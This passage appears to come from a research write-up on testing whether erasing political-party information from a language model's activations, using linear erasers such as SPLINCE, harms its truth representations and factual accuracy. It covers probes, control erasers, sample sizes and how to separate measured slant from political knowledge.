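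Three truth probes would help locate any damage: the original linear probe left unchanged, a new linear probe, and a new nonlinear one. If only the unchanged probe gets worse, the truth information is still there but has moved or shrunk, and SPLINCE might help the model's later layers use it. If the new linear probe also gets worse, SPLINCE can't undo the loss. Under the formula, the new linear probe's explained variance on factual statements should fall by about the factor 1 − c². A much larger fall would suggest too little data or an error in the code.

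To test whether the model itself still answers correctly, which probes can't show, researchers would run it with the eraser at one layer and then with concept scrubbing at every layer. Each time, they would measure its accuracy on a general factual benchmark and on four kinds of political claim: true and false claims that the left welcomes, and true and false claims that the right welcomes. A fall in accuracy on all four kinds would point to general damage or a loss of truth signal. If accuracy fell only on true claims that the left welcomes and false claims that the right welcomes, the eraser would have pushed the model's factual judgements to the right.

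The test needs many claims because the damage could be small. If there are 400 claims of each kind and the eraser changes whether the model is right on one claim in ten, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points. The test could then reliably detect only changes larger than about 3 points.

Editing the activations might cause some damage regardless of what is removed. AlDahoul and Zaki compared the direction they studied with 40 random directions of the same length. Random directions are too weak a control for erasure, so researchers could instead fit one eraser to shuffled left and right labels and another to an unrelated distinction, such as whether a sentence is about sport or cooking. If erasing the left-right distinction reduces factual accuracy by 4 points and erasing the sport-cooking distinction reduces it by 3, little of the loss is specific to politics.

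### Removing slant or removing political knowledge

Some factual questions are about partisanship itself. A model that can't represent party would struggle to say which party's senators voted for the Affordable Care Act. This doesn't matter for a truth detector, which can read a copy of the activations with party information erased while the model runs unchanged. In a chatbot, erasing that information from the model itself would remove this knowledge along with the bias.

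The test should therefore measure the model's own slant separately from its knowledge of who holds which position. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compared models' predicted votes with verified parliamentary records to see which parties the models resembled. The same records could be used to measure both slant, by asking a model how it would vote on a motion, and knowledge, by asking how a given party voted. A successful eraser would bring the model's own votes closer to balance without making its answers about the parties less accurate.

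A linear eraser's success depends on the labels it is fitted to. "Gun laws should be stricter" endorses a left-leaning position, while "Democrats tend to support stricter gun laws" only reports one. With enough sentences of both kinds, researchers could give each sentence one label for the side it endorses and another for the side it describes. They could then use SPLINCE to erase the endorsement label from the model's representations while preserving their covariance with the description label. This would fail if the model represented endorsement and description in the same way. In Kim and colleagues' essay on immigration, the probe responded to arguments that the text only described, which suggests that the two representations overlap.
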